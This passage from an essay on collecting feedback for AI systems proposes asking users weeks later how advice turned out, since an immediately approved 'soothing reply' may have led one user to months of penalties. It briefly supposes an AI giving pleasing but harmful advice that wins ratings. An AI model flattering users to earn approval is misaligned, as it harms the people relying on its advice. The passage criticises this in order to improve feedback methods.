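Users need a different arrangement, because they would probably recognise their own conversations if a company showed them again. The company could instead ask a user some weeks later how the advice had turned out. He might not reply, and the users who do will be a skewed sample. But unlike the rater, he will have learned something in the meantime. The man who gave the soothing reply a thumbs-up in spring could report in autumn that it had led to several months of penalties.
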